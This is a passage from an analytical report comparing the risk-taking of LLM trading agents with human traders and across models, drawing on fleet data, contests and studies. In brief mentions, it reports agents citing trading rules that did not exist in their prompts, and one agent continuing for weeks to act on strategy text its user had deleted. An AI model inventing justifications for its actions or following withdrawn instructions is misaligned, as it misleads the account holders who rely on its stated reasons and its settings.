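| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5.0x | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5.0x | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5.0x | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5.0x | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.0x | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5.0x | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage did not change with volatility, and the rank correlation between the two across individual positions was −0.001. Notional size had a correlation of +0.165 with volatility, so agents tended to take larger positions in more volatile coins, the opposite of what limiting risk would require.

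The target-volatility rule gives a rough measure of this error. If the Sharpe ratio is the same in every group, position size should be inversely proportional to volatility. An investor comfortable with $3,500 in the least volatile group should then hold about $615 in the most volatile, where the agents' median was $5,000. A typical one-day swing on the median position grew from about $53 to about $430 between those groups. If the expected return is constant instead of the Sharpe ratio, the Kelly formula gives an even smaller position, because it divides by the variance.

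(A $5,000 position is half of a $10,000 account, which looks hard to square with the fleet's median effective leverage of 0.096x. That lower figure comes from a later snapshot, and accounts with little or nothing open may have pulled it down.)

Excluding liquidations, the median loss rose with volatility, from 0.085% in the least volatile group to 0.536% in the most volatile. The loss was 6.3 times as large and the volatility 5.7 times as high, which is roughly what one would expect if the agents traded equally badly in every group and never adjusted for volatility.

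The liquidation rate climbs steeply over the first three groups and then stays around 4%, even though volatility more than doubles between the third group and the sixth. The median leverage doesn't explain the liquidations either. The fleet's trading simulator used a maintenance margin of 0.4%, so a 5x long position survives a price fall of up to 19.7%. That is more than two typical daily moves in the most volatile group and about 13 in the least volatile, and in mid-August half of the fleet's positions closed within about two hours. Many of the liquidated positions therefore probably carried much more than 5x leverage. The real exchange requires more maintenance margin, so the agents would have been liquidated sooner there.

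Barton and colleagues read the flat leverage as a sign that agents treat leverage as a setting, regardless of the market. The same table also supports critics who say that models size bets badly. A user who chose a medium risk level still left the model to adjust each coin's leverage for volatility, and the model did not.

### Where the liquidations happened

The 205 liquidations made up 3.2% of the positions but 74% of the gross losses. Of the 205, 128 (62%) happened to agents that combined the highest trading-frequency setting with a momentum strategy, which is a bet that recent price moves will continue. These agents held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of all the others. Momentum agents at lower frequency settings closed 411 positions with no liquidations.

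The pattern comes from 70 different agents, so one reckless agent cannot be responsible. Barton and colleagues also compared positions day by day, in case these agents had been active on bad days. The odds of liquidation were still 22 times as high in this group, with an interval of 13 to 37.

It is less clear why agents set to trade more often held riskier positions. The frequency slider governs how often an agent trades, and there is no obvious reason why frequent trading should make each position so much more dangerous. The owners of these agents may also have asked for more risk in other ways, such as by naming high leverage in their strategies. Comparing positions from the same day does not rule that out. Comparing agents with the same risk slider setting and the same requested leverage would come much closer to doing so. The paper also mentions only 19 users, so the 70 agents may reflect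 the preferences of a few people.

Even so, the pattern is useful to platform operators. An operator who checked two settings in advance could have found most of the accounts that later blew up, without reading the models' reasoning. Requiring the agents to state how far they were from liquidation did not lead them to take smaller positions.

### What the software put on display

The information shown to the agents also influenced which coins they bought. Agents in the second fleet saw a list of nine coins: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the most trading volume. They could trade other coins too, but 46.5% of their entries were in coins on the list, compared with the 8.9% expected from random picking.

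Agents might have preferred big movers even without a list, so Barton and colleagues compared the third-biggest gainer, which was listed, with the fourth, which was not. The two coins had usually behaved almost identically. Agents entered the third-ranked coin 290 times and the fourth-ranked coin 160 times, and a statistical model of the jump at the cut-off estimated the effect of being listed at 1.75x (interval 1.49 to 2.06). This method, called regression discontinuity, comes close to an experiment because an arbitrary cut-off determines which coin is shown. The result is the best causal evidence from either fleet while it was trading.

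The result directly concerns only which coins the agents chose, not how much they staked, but that choice affects risk because a list of the biggest movers is also a list of volatile coins. Agents entered coins that had just moved more than 0.75% in an hour about two and a half times as often as such moves occurred. They didn't adjust their leverage for volatility, so a display that steered them towards more volatile coins also made their accounts riskier. Replacing it with an alphabetical list might reduce the risk without any change to the instructions, though the group has not tried this.

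### When the text and the sliders disagree

A user may set the frequency slider to its minimum and then write a strategy that requires constant trading. The two fleets resolved such conflicts in opposite ways.

In the first fleet, the activity slider mostly had more effect than strategy text on how often agents traded. At the lowest setting, agents with insistent text traded on 3.95% of calls, compared with 1.51% for those without it, while agents at the top setting traded on 16.8%. In the second fleet, strategy text routinely overrode the slider, and agents traded much more often than their users had set.

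The first fleet's result is slightly puzzling given the April account of its prompt. According to Barton and colleagues, the prompt told the model to obey hard limits first, then high-priority strategies that ordered an immediate or triggered action, then medium-priority strategies, then the sliders, and finally low-priority suggestions. Much of the strategy text therefore ranked above the sliders. A general demand to trade more may not have counted as an order for an immediate or triggered action, which would explain part of the gap between the written ranking and what the agents did.

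Only the hard limits were binding. Even a high-priority strategy could not override the vault's maximum trade size, which users could set anywhere from 5% to 100%. A user who wanted a firm ceiling had to set that maximum rather than rely on the trade-size slider.

The September paper treats which control takes precedence as a design decision for the platform's builder. That is plausible, but the fleets also ran different models in different markets, and the newer Qwen model may give more weight to free text. Agents could also keep acting on deleted instructions. One agent in the second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that was no longer in its settings, and it was still citing that text three weeks later.

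### Changing the prompt and keeping the model

Prompt experiments avoid many of these problems because the researcher chooses the wording and can keep the model the same. Before the first fleet launched, DX Research Group revised its prompt 24 times in about three weeks. To compare versions of the prompt, it replayed 3,000 saved situations with the same market data, portfolios and settings.

Numbers in the prompt caused particular trouble. One version gave agents at each activity level a minimum rate for doing nothing, which the group meant as loose guidance but the model treated as a target. Agents at activity level 5 traded on 8.3% of calls, less than the 10.7% at level 3, until the group replaced the numbers with comparative language. Some agents also read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal thirds, and kept trading to get back to that split. A model may therefore treat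 a cap in its prompt as the recommended size.

The order of the text also mattered. When the group moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, keeping the wording, model and market the same, the share of reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.

The largest change in exposure came from rewriting a passage about the event's rules. Every few days the organisers eliminated the smallest token and compensated its holders. An early prompt mentioned the token's falling price first, and agents rushed to sell. After the group rewrote the passage to begin with the compensation, the share of their money that agents had invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% in the affected test group. Other edits may have contributed, but a rise of that size from changes to the prompt is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has the same appetite for risk in every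 account.

Better wording reduced citations of invented rules but did not eliminate them. In testing, 57% of sell decisions cited rules that did not exist, such as a "Rule A", and prompt revisions cut this to 3%. When agents traded real money, they still cited invented rules in 13.3% of trades at first, falling to 6.1% over the three weeks. The testing and live measures differ, so they are not exactly comparable. But the group had frozen the prompt by the time live trading began, so something other than its wording was affecting the rate.

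DX Research Group has a commercial interest in these findings because it builds the software around models. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) provides independent support. Wang had agents trade US stocks once a week through replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. In one part of the study, Wang added rules to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt one at a time and compared runs with and without each rule, matched on market period and random seed. A rule to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut the share of the account in stocks by 30.3 percentage points on average, and the share fell in all six pairs.

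When Luna was told to keep 30% in cash at all times, its share in stocks fell by 36.7 points. The account could not borrow, so even if it had been fully invested before, Luna must have held at least 36.7% in cash, more than the rule required. A 25% cap on any single stock had a much smaller effect, 7.6 points. None of the rules measurably improved returns. With only six pairs and one model, the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction is not in doubt, and one sentence in a prompt can change an agent's exposure by about a third of the account.

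### Where the model still matters

These experiments show that settings and wording can change the risk a great deal, but not that the choice of model changes it little. Testing that would require varying the model while keeping everything else the same, which DX Research Group did not do in either fleet. The first fleet used a single model, and 86 of the 91 active agents in the second ran on one model, so almost all the visible differences had to come from users, settings and markets. The group compared three models on replayed decisions, but it scored the quality of the decisions rather than the size of the bets.

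The group chose its first model by running candidates through 250 trading situations and having another model, Claude Opus 4.7, select the best and worst responses. Barton and colleagues later suspected that following instructions literally had been an advantage in this screen. If so, the model they found to follow its instructions was unusually obedient, and a more opinionated one might have given the sliders less weight.

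The 5x median could reflect a tendency of the model. Barton and colleagues do not trace where the number comes from when a user names no leverage. It could come from the prompt template or from the model's training, which includes a great deal of human writing about trading. Gemini's bets in the Crystal Ball game were all multiples of five, even though the game had no slider. A simple test would be to swap the model and keep the accounts the same. If the median stayed at 5x, the software would be the more likely source.

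There is some evidence that the setting affects whether models use leverage. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accounts that allowed positions worth up to twice the account's value, and told them so in the prompt. None of them borrowed, and their positions averaged 47% of account value. But Elm Wealth's models borrowed heavily in the Crystal Ball game, where they had the next day's news to bet on. Another setting, Hyperliquid, requires agents to state a leverage multiple with every order. The models also differed across these settings, so the evidence is only suggestive.

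In *When Agents Trade* (2025), Qian, Peng and colleagues ran four agent designs with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, in live markets for two months. They concluded that the design changed behaviour and results more than the model did. Their agents could only buy, sell or hold and could not choose the amount, so the study is relevant to trading style but hardly at all to bet size. The effect of the model was also not always small, as one design returned 40.8% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 and 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. All the models in that study are now old. *CSTrader* (2026) tested several models within one design on a market for virtual items. Qwen-Max traded with low volatility, while DeepSeek-V3.2 took more risk and was more exposed to crashes.

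Wang's main experiment is more useful here because it gave six models the same prompt, with no specified trading style, and let them choose their position sizes. Market beta is the percentage by which a portfolio typically moves when the market moves 1%. In the 2026 period, GPT-5.6 Luna had an average beta of 0.35 over six runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.70 over four. That difference is equivalent to moving about 35% of the account from cash into ordinary stocks with a beta near 1, which is slightly more than the effect of the rule to hold 30% cash in bad markets.

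The effect of a setting also depends on the model. When Wang removed the news headlines from the prompt, Luna put 13.9 percentage points more of its account into stocks, while Gemini put in 6.4 points less. An operator who has tuned the settings for one model therefore cannot assume they will produce the same level of risk after upgrading to another.

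## Whether agents take more risk than human traders

The alternative to a trading agent is often a person, and people also bet too much. More than a quarter of the players in Haghani and Dewey's experiment went bust betting on a coin biased in their favour. An agent that bets more than theory recommends could still be safer than the person it replaces.

### The Aster contest

The most striking evidence for that view comes from a contest held by the crypto exchange Aster in December 2025. Seventy people and 30 AI agents each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures for two weeks. Aster's rules document, *Human vs AI*, lists GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok among the AI team's models.

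In a live trading competition, the human traders lost 32.22% of their money overall and the agents lost 4.48%, according to The Daily Hodl's *Aster ‘Human Versus AI’ Live Trading Competition Season One Concludes* (2026), a sponsored press release from Aster. The exchange liquidated 43% of the human traders and none of the agents.

People also had the best results. ForkLog's *Human Team Defeated by AI in Aster Trading Tournament* reports that the winner, a trader called ProMint, made a profit of $13,650. The best agent came eighth. Aster's *Human vs AI Season 2* says that humans "dominated" all 58 leaderboard snapshots, which may mean that a person was in first place in each one.

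On 23 December, just before the end, 29 of the human accounts held less than $10, and 27 of those held less than $1 (MEXC, 2025). The worst agent still had $5,180.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 | 30 |
| Overall return | −32.22% | −4.48% |
| Total loss (approximate) | $225,500 | $13,400 |
| Share liquidated | 43% | 0% |
| Best final rank | 1st | 8th |
| Lowest balance on 23 December | under $1 | $5,180 |

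The 29 empty accounts had lost about $290,000, more than the whole human team lost. Nobody could add money to an account, so those 29 stayed empty, and the other 41 people must have finished about $64,000 ahead, an average gain of 16%. That average partly reflects hindsight, because it leaves out everyone whose bets went badly wrong, but it does show that the typical person in this contest did not lose a third of their money.

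Luck is an unlikely explanation for the survival of all 30 agents, but this is much less certain than the number of agents suggests. If each agent had independently run the same 43% risk of liquidation as the human traders, all 30 would have survived about once in 20 million contests. However, agents built on the same few models may trade alike. If the 30 agents amounted to only five distinct strategies, all five would have survived 6% of the time.

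Not all the agents were cautious, either. The one with $5,180 had lost 48% of its money in two weeks. Most investors would call that a disaster, even though the exchange never had to step in.

The press release also lists individual gains of more than $19,000 and losses of nearly $18,000, which are hard to reconcile with accounts that started at $10,000 and a winner who made $13,650. Aster does not explain these figures, but they may be swings during the contest, such as a trader making a large profit and then losing it.

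### A contest with free losses

Aster covered every loss and let people keep every profit, which changes what a sensible contestant should do. Suppose a contestant stakes the whole account on a fair bet that either multiplies it by m or wipes it out. The chance of winning is 1/m. With the contestant's own money, the expected profit would be zero and the Kelly stake would be zero too. When someone else pays for the losses, the expected profit is

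(1/m) × (m − 1) × $10,000 = $10,000 × (1 − 1/m).

A contestant who leaves the money in cash then gets nothing. A double-or-nothing bet earns the contestant $5,000 on average, and a one-in-ten chance of multiplying the account tenfold earns $9,000 on average.

The prizes made gambling even more attractive. The trader with the highest profit would receive $100,000 if human, so ProMint's prize under the rules was more than seven times the trading profit. The other profitable human traders split $50,000 in proportion to their gains.

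The human contestants had one incentive to avoid losses, because the shared pool would double if their team had the higher overall return. But a contestant who lost everything lowered the team's return by only 1.4 percentage points, so for most people this would have been a weak reason to limit their risk.

Aster also chose its human traders by their trading volume and profit over the previous 60 days. Both criteria favour people who place large bets, and the coin-toss simulations showed that someone taking ruinous risks can easily make a profit over two months. The contestants were therefore probably bolder than ordinary traders even before the prizes could influence them.

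The agents faced different conditions from the human traders. The rules offered them no prize, and ForkLog describes them as "specially trained". Aster's rules and results do not include the agents' instructions, their leverage or any limits on their positions. A cap on leverage could explain why none were liquidated, since a long position at 5x survives a price fall of almost a fifth. Not all models avoid leverage on their own, as Claude ran its account at 7.4x effective leverage in Alpha Arena. Aster's agents may therefore have survived largely because of how their builders set them up.

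Avoiding liquidation is also a low standard, because an account can lose most of its money without being liquidated. The first of DX Research Group's fleets could not borrow, so no exchange could liquidate its accounts, and its agents survived in the sense that Aster uses. But Barton and colleagues report that the median account finished with 49% of its starting value and that only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Memecoins and a 2.3% trading fee make that market unusually harsh, and the users had often asked for large trades.

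Aster ran a second season from 22 to 29 January 2026 with 70 people, 40 of them invited professionals. It used virtual money and cut the top prize to $30,000. Struct's *Will a human or an AI win the Aster trading competition?* records a last prediction-market price of 99.9 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar if the agents won, so the agents probably won again. But losses still cost the contestants nothing, and overall return does not measure how much risk either team took.

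The contest is good evidence that people will gamble recklessly when someone else pays for their losses, but much weaker evidence about how they would manage their own savings.

### People in the Crystal Ball game

Elm Wealth's newspaper game is a closer comparison because people and models read the same front pages and traded the same two markets. The firm first gave 120 adults with financial training $50 each in real money. They broke even on average, and about one in six went bust. Elm Wealth judged them poor at predicting market direction and worse at sizing their bets.

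About 60,000 people have since played a free online version with $1 million of pretend money, and they did substantially worse than the paid players. Gross leverage averaged 25x when they played alone and 30x in a later version where people compete against the four models. Players in the later version used the maximum leverage on 10% of plays, up from 6%, and about 20% of them went bust.

Competition may have made people bolder, but Elm did not assign players to the two versions at random, so the people who chose to compete against AI may already have been more willing to gamble.

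These figures can be compared with the models' bets only if both are measured the same way. Gross leverage normally means effective leverage, with long and short positions both counted in full. Elm does not define the term and lists the models' stock and bond bets separately, so the two have to be added to match the normal definition.

| Player | Mean stock bet | Mean bond bet | Gross leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
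| GPT-5 | 6.9x | 5.6x | 12.5x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.8x | 7.8x | 18.6x |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7x | 11.2x | 22.9x |
| Grok 4 Fast | 11.9x | 11.3x | 23.2x |
| People online, playing alone | not reported | not reported | 25x |
| People online, against the models | not reported | not reported | 30x |

All four models bet less than the average person online, but Gemini and Grok were close to the solo players. Someone who set Grok's 11.9x stock bet beside the people's 25x would wrongly conclude that people took twice as much risk. (If Elm's figure for people is an average per market, the gap really is that wide, and the models still come out lower.)

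Among the more powerful versions that Elm also tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It bet 14.6x on stocks and 17.6x on bonds, a total of 32.2x, which is higher than either human average.

Elm's target for a typical wealthy investor has an upper limit of a 15% daily standard deviation. For the four models in the table, each 1x of gross leverage produced daily swings of about 1.5% to 1.8% of the account, so the limit corresponds to gross leverage of roughly 8x to 10x. GPT-5 was somewhat above the limit, and the other three were at about double it or more. The average solo player would have been at two and a half to three times the limit if their mix of bets was similar.

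The average of 25x may not describe a typical player, though. According to Elm Wealth, many people took far too much risk while quite a few took very little. Elm gives no median, but if a minority of heavy gamblers raised the average, the median person could have bet less than Grok, or even less than GPT-5.

The professionals did better, finishing with $2.3 million on average. Elm had invited five successful macro traders (six, according to the August reprint), who bet on broad economic trends. They included the founder of a large hedge fund and the head of trading at a major US bank. Their bet sizes varied, but Elm thought most of the traders had bet sensible amounts if they had expected results close to the ones they got.

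That caveat matters because heavy bets usually look right when a trader has just done well. Elm's June article also gives no leverage figures for the professionals, so the comparison with them depends on Elm's judgment. Still, the pattern is plausible. In choosing how much to stake, the models fell between the average online player and an experienced professional.

Final wealth depends on both the size of bets and skill at reading the news. Over about 200 sessions, Claude finished ahead of its human opponents 76% of the time, ChatGPT 63%, Grok 51% and Gemini 43%. Gemini lost to people more often than it beat them, so an investor who chose it over an ordinary player would have gained little from its slightly lower average leverage.

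The players also had different things at stake. Losing $50 is a small setback for someone who works in finance, and losing pretend money is no setback at all, but Elm told the models that the $1 million was all of the investor's financial wealth. A person may reasonably risk $50 for entertainment, so even the same leverage would be a worse mistake for a model told it is managing a client's life savings.

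However, only the people knew that the days were unusually volatile. This gave them more reason to be careful, but on average they bet more than the models.

### Agents and retail traders on Hyperliquid

Games and contests attract people who want to play, but Barton and colleagues compared their second fleet with people who were already trading on Hyperliquid, in the same market and over the same days in August 2026. The human sample was 1,961 traders from the exchange's leaderboard who had between $1,000 and $100,000 in their accounts.

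| Measure | Agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money (4 days) | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per completed trade (4 days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Median holding time (4 days) | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Share of new positions that were long | about 78% | about 60% |
| Median effective leverage | 0.096x | 0.022x |
| Median chosen leverage | 5.0x | not reported |

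This result is the opposite of Aster's. The agents did worse than the people on every measure of profit, and their effective leverage was more than four times as high.

Both effective leverage figures are still very small. On a $10,000 account, 0.096x means positions worth $960. At a chosen leverage of 5x, those positions need only $192 of margin, and under isolated margin they don't put the remaining $9,808 at risk. If every position lost 10% of its value, the account would lose $96, or just under 1%. The median retail trader, with positions worth $220 on an account of the same size, would lose $22. An agent can therefore be four times as exposed as a person and still take little risk with the account.

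If the 0.096x figure is an average over time, it could be consistent with the fleet's much larger median position. An agent that held a $5,000 position on a $10,000 account for a fifth of the day, and nothing for the rest, would average 0.1x. Barton and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 0.096x figure.

The agents' higher effective leverage more likely came from larger positions relative to the account than from more time in the market. Over the four days, the agents completed about three trades each, while the 1,961 people completed about eight each, with similar holding times. The count of profitable accounts uses a larger group of 4,828 people, and spreading the trades over that group gives about three each. On either count, the people were in the market at least as much as the agents.

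Account size complicates the comparison between agents and human traders. Nearly all the agents had $10,000 of pretend money set aside for trading. A person might keep $50,000 on the exchange and trade with only $2,000 of it, which would lower their effective leverage without making their individual trades safer. Someone else might keep most of their savings in a bank and trade aggressively with $1,500 on the exchange. Researchers cannot use exchange data to distinguish either person from a trader whose whole wealth is in the account.

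Pretend money probably made the agents' accounts riskier, because the owners who chose their settings had nothing to lose by choosing bold ones, much like Aster's contestants. The fleet's simulator also made the agents' reported results better than they would have been for the same trades with real money. It filled orders at the current price with no slippage (the extra cost of a trade that moves the price or arrives late), charged no funding, and was slow to liquidate.

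The leaderboard sample probably made the people look better than retail traders as a whole, because a trader who lost nearly everything would no longer have the $1,000 needed to be included. If 43% of Aster's contestants had traded on Hyperliquid, lost their money and left, a sample taken afterwards would have missed them. Barton and colleagues call the benchmark "matched", but it is matched only on dates and a broad range of account sizes, not on skill, strategy or the coins traded.

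Four days is also a short time. Barton and colleagues warn that trades on the same day share the same market moves, and that treating them as independent makes the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. The agents' win rate came from 353 trades, which would normally give a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Multiplying that by 2.5 gives about 6.5 points, so the 9-point gap in win rate between the agents and the people no longer looks decisive. The gap in profitable accounts, 15% against 53%, is much harder to dismiss.

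The direction of the trades offers some evidence about concentration. If all positions were the same size, the agents, with 78% of their positions long, would have had 56 cents of net exposure to rising prices for every dollar traded, while the people, with 60% long, would have had 20 cents. Most coins fall together in a crash, so the agents' positions would have offset each other much less than the people's. However, these figures are for whole groups, so they don't show how many agents held several long positions at once or how many different coins a typical person held.

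### Trading one stock at a time

Researchers can also give people and agents the same information about the same stocks and ask what they would buy. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 students and faculty members at Harvard to trade Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in a simulation of the first quarter of 2024. On each simulated day, they saw recent prices, then company accounts, market indicators, news and social media sentiment. They made a decision at each stage and then chose a final trade of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

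The human participants had moderate returns and moderate drawdowns, which are falls in an account from its highest point so far. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Grok-4 earned about 30% on average, but their maximum drawdowns, the largest such falls, were about 12%. Li and colleagues conclude that large models trade aggressively, with limited risk control.

But these agents traded under "full allocation", which committed the whole account to each trade, while the people could choose smaller trades. Buying and holding the three stocks also produced high returns and large drawdowns. An agent that must put all its money into a stock when it buys will have roughly the risk of that stock, however much risk it would otherwise choose to take.

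When GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4 could trade part of the account, returns dropped from 29.6% to 12.5% and the maximum drawdown from 12.1% to 5.0%. Both fell to about 42% of their earlier level, as they would if the agents made much the same trades with two fifths of the money. The allocation rule therefore seems to explain most of the difference in risk.

Some smaller models were more cautious than the human participants. Gemini-2.5-lite and Claude-Haiku-4.5 earned less than 4% and had drawdowns below 2.5%. The participants therefore fell in the middle of the agents' range of risk.

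Memory could also have affected the models' bets. They were trading a period from early 2024, and some may have learned from their training data that Nvidia's shares then rose sharply. If so, betting heavily on that rise was not overconfidence. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test in early 2026 that used only current information, but it had no human participants.

One of their findings does count against the idea that agents are steadier. People's early decisions usually agreed with their final trade, while the agents' early decisions often differed sharply from theirs, with most of the agreement appearing only at the last stage. A person watching such an agent would have had little warning of its final position. An agent can be unsteady in this way and still avoid large losses, or the reverse.

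The experiment cannot show whether agents diversify less than people, because each simulation involved a single stock. Li and colleagues acknowledge that portfolios of several stocks might change the relation between risk and return.

### From forecast to position

People often fail to act on their own predictions. An investor may expect shares to do well and still leave money in a savings account out of caution, inattention or reluctance to fill in forms. Stefano Giglio and colleagues found in 2021 that investors who expected higher returns held more shares, but the effect was surprisingly small. An agent doesn't put off paperwork, so its opinions might affect its positions more strongly than a person's would.

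*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Most markets contained 20 copies of one model. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds. In every round it predicted the share price over several horizons, then placed its orders.

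Agents that predicted higher returns were more likely to buy. When an agent's shortest-range forecast was 10 percentage points higher, the agent was 5 to 7 points more likely to be a net buyer in the next round. For the forecast ten rounds ahead, the increase was about 2 points. Ouyang and Sui describe this link as much tighter than the one Giglio and colleagues found in people.

Those numbers do not establish that the link is tighter, because Ouyang and Sui measured whether an agent bought more than it sold, while the human research measured how much of their portfolios people held in shares. A 5-point change in the chance of buying cannot be compared directly with a change in the size of a holding. The simulated market also had no people in it, and the agents could not borrow or sell short, so the experiment does not show how large their positions would become on an exchange like Hyperliquid.

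The format of the task may have strengthened the link too. Each agent wrote its forecasts and then its orders in the same answer. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, and Ouyang and Sui suggest that the forecast acted as a prompt for the trade. People in a survey state their expectations at one time and manage their portfolios at another. They might also follow their forecasts more closely if they had to write one down seconds before every trade. The prompt also told the agents that their only aim was to maximize their final wealth, which gave them no reason to hold back from a bet they expected to win.

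A strong link between forecasts and holdings can be reasonable. The Merton share rises in proportion to the expected excess return, so an investor who trusts a higher forecast should hold more. In the earlier example, an expected excess return of 4% justified a 52% holding. If the forecast rises to 8%, the holding should double to 104%, which requires a small loan.

The danger comes from bad forecasts. If the true figure is still 4%, an investor who follows the formula now holds twice the right amount, while one who has not traded still holds 52%. Inertia can therefore protect people from their own errors. The agents in this experiment made many errors, because their forecasts followed recent price changes even though they knew that the share's fundamental value was constant. A 10% rise in the latest round was associated with a forecast return over the next ten rounds that was 4 to 6 percentage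 points higher.

A reasonable hypothesis is that an agent that acts promptly on its forecasts takes bigger risks than a person with the same opinions. The overconfident forecasts in KellyBench show how expensive this could be. Testing the hypothesis would require people and agents to make forecasts and choose position sizes in the same market.

### What a fair comparison requires

Modest changes would make the Crystal Ball game a much better test. People and models should receive the same description of the investor, warning about volatile days and maximum leverage. Elm could then publish the median gross leverage for each group, including the professionals, and the share of accounts that went bust.

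Getting the incentives right is harder, since a model has no savings to lose. The human traders could manage a client's real money for a fee that falls when the client loses, with the agents instructed to serve the same client. This would remove the free gamble that distorted Aster's contest. It would also match the decision most account holders face, which is whether to trust their money to an agent or a human manager.

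Agents should be compared with the people who would otherwise make the trades. For someone who would otherwise trade alone, that means ordinary retail traders, including those who lost everything and quit, and for a fund deciding whether to replace its staff, it means professionals. The models in the Crystal Ball game bet less than retail traders and probably more than professionals, so a single average for "humans" would mislead both the individual and the fund.

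If the harness imposes a leverage cap or automatic stop-losses on the agents, the human traders should have the same limits, or the researchers should run the agents both with and without them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a low liquidation rate comes from the model's judgment or from the software that checks its orders.

Because ruin is rare, the groups would have to be fairly large. An experiment would need about 110 independent participants per group to distinguish reliably between a ruin rate of one in six and a rate of one in twenty. A hundred copies of one model would not count as a hundred participants if they all made the same bets. Researchers would get an answer sooner by measuring position sizes, because they can record effective leverage and concentration throughout the test without waiting for anyone to go bust.

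## Whether risk appetite differs between models

Comparisons between agents and people average over models that may differ a great deal. In the Crystal Ball game, for example, GPT-5 bet about half as much as Grok 4 Fast. The gap could reflect a lasting trait, but it could also come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. A trait should reappear when the same models trade on other days, in other markets and under other instructions. If it does, someone choosing a model for an account could test for it in advance.

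### Six models with one prompt

Season 1 of Alpha Arena, the crypto contest, ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. All six models had the same prompt and data, and each traded $10,000 of real money. Two news reports differ on the final balances. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* lists each model's gain or loss, while ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

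| Model | Balance (Protos) | Balance (ForkLog) | Habits that Nof1 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 | largest positions, tightest stops, one or two positions at a time |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 | loose stops |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 | one or two positions at a time, rarely short |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 | few trades, loose stops, often short |
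| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 | most trades, often short |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 | small positions, often short |

On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost 28% to 30% of their money. The ranking also depended heavily on the closing date. According to Protos, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by 27 October, so in the last week Qwen lost about 40% of its account and DeepSeek about half.

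The clearest difference Nof1 reported was in position size, with Qwen consistently taking the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. The fees are consistent with this. Hyperliquid charges fees on notional value, and Qwen paid $1,654 compared with Gemini's $1,331, although Nof1 described Gemini as the most active trader.

However, a position's risk depends on its stop-loss as well as its size, and Qwen also set the tightest stop-losses. A $30,000 position with a stop 1% away puts $300 at risk, the same as a $10,000 position with a stop 3% away, provided both stops fill near their prices. Nof1's post doesn't give position sizes or stop distances, so Qwen's planned losses may have been closer to the other models' than its positions suggest.

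The number of positions can also be a misleading measure of concentration. Claude and Qwen usually held only one or two, while some other models held most or all of the six coins. But coins tend to fall together, so six long positions can be almost as concentrated as one. Mixing long and short positions would spread the risk better.

Qwen usually gave the highest confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 the lowest. While the season was still running, Nof1 judged that confidence had no apparent connection with performance. Qwen finished first and GPT-5 last, but six accounts over two weeks are too little evidence to show that confidence predicts profit.

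### How Claude sized its bitcoin trade

In its reasoning for a 20x bitcoin trade on 19 October, Claude started from the $8,309 of cash in its account. It set aside 40% of that, $3,323, as margin and multiplied by 20, which gave about $66,500, or 0.62 bitcoin. The order filled at $108,026, for a notional value of about $67,000 on an account worth $10,259. Together with the XRP position Claude already held, the trade brought the account's effective leverage to 7.7x.

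This calculation does not take into account how likely the trade was to succeed. The 40%, the 20x and the distance to the stop (1.5% below the price Claude saw) are all round numbers.

Kelly's formula can still be used to check the result. Claude stood to gain about $1,840 at its profit target or lose about $1,030, a tenth of the account, at its stop. If the price moved randomly without a trend, it would reach the target first 36% of the time, and the bet would break even before fees. Risking $1,030 would match the full Kelly stake only if the chance of reaching the target first were about 42%.

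Claude gave the trade a confidence score of 0.72. If that was a probability, the Kelly stake would have been 56% of the account, so risking a tenth was restrained. But Protos reports that all six models won only 25% to 30% of their trades. At a 30% win rate, a bet with these payoffs loses money on average, and the Kelly stake is zero. The reported win rates cover trades with many different targets and stops, so they are only a rough guide to this one.

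The 20x multiple itself added little to the planned risk, because the liquidation price, 3.75% below entry, was well beyond the stop.

### What the prompt encouraged

Nof1 had tuned the prompt towards large bets. In early tests the models traded too often for tiny gains, and fees wiped out their profits, so Nof1 introduced leverage, encouraged "fewer but larger, higher-conviction positions", and tied position size to each model's stated confidence. Claude's few large positions were therefore in line with the prompt, and are weak evidence of what it would do with a neutral one.

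Every model had the same prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain why Qwen bet more than GPT-5. But the prompt tied bet size to reported confidence, so the models may have bet differently because they report confidence differently. A model that habitually reports 0.9 where another reports 0.6 will take bigger positions, even if the two are equally willing to take risks.

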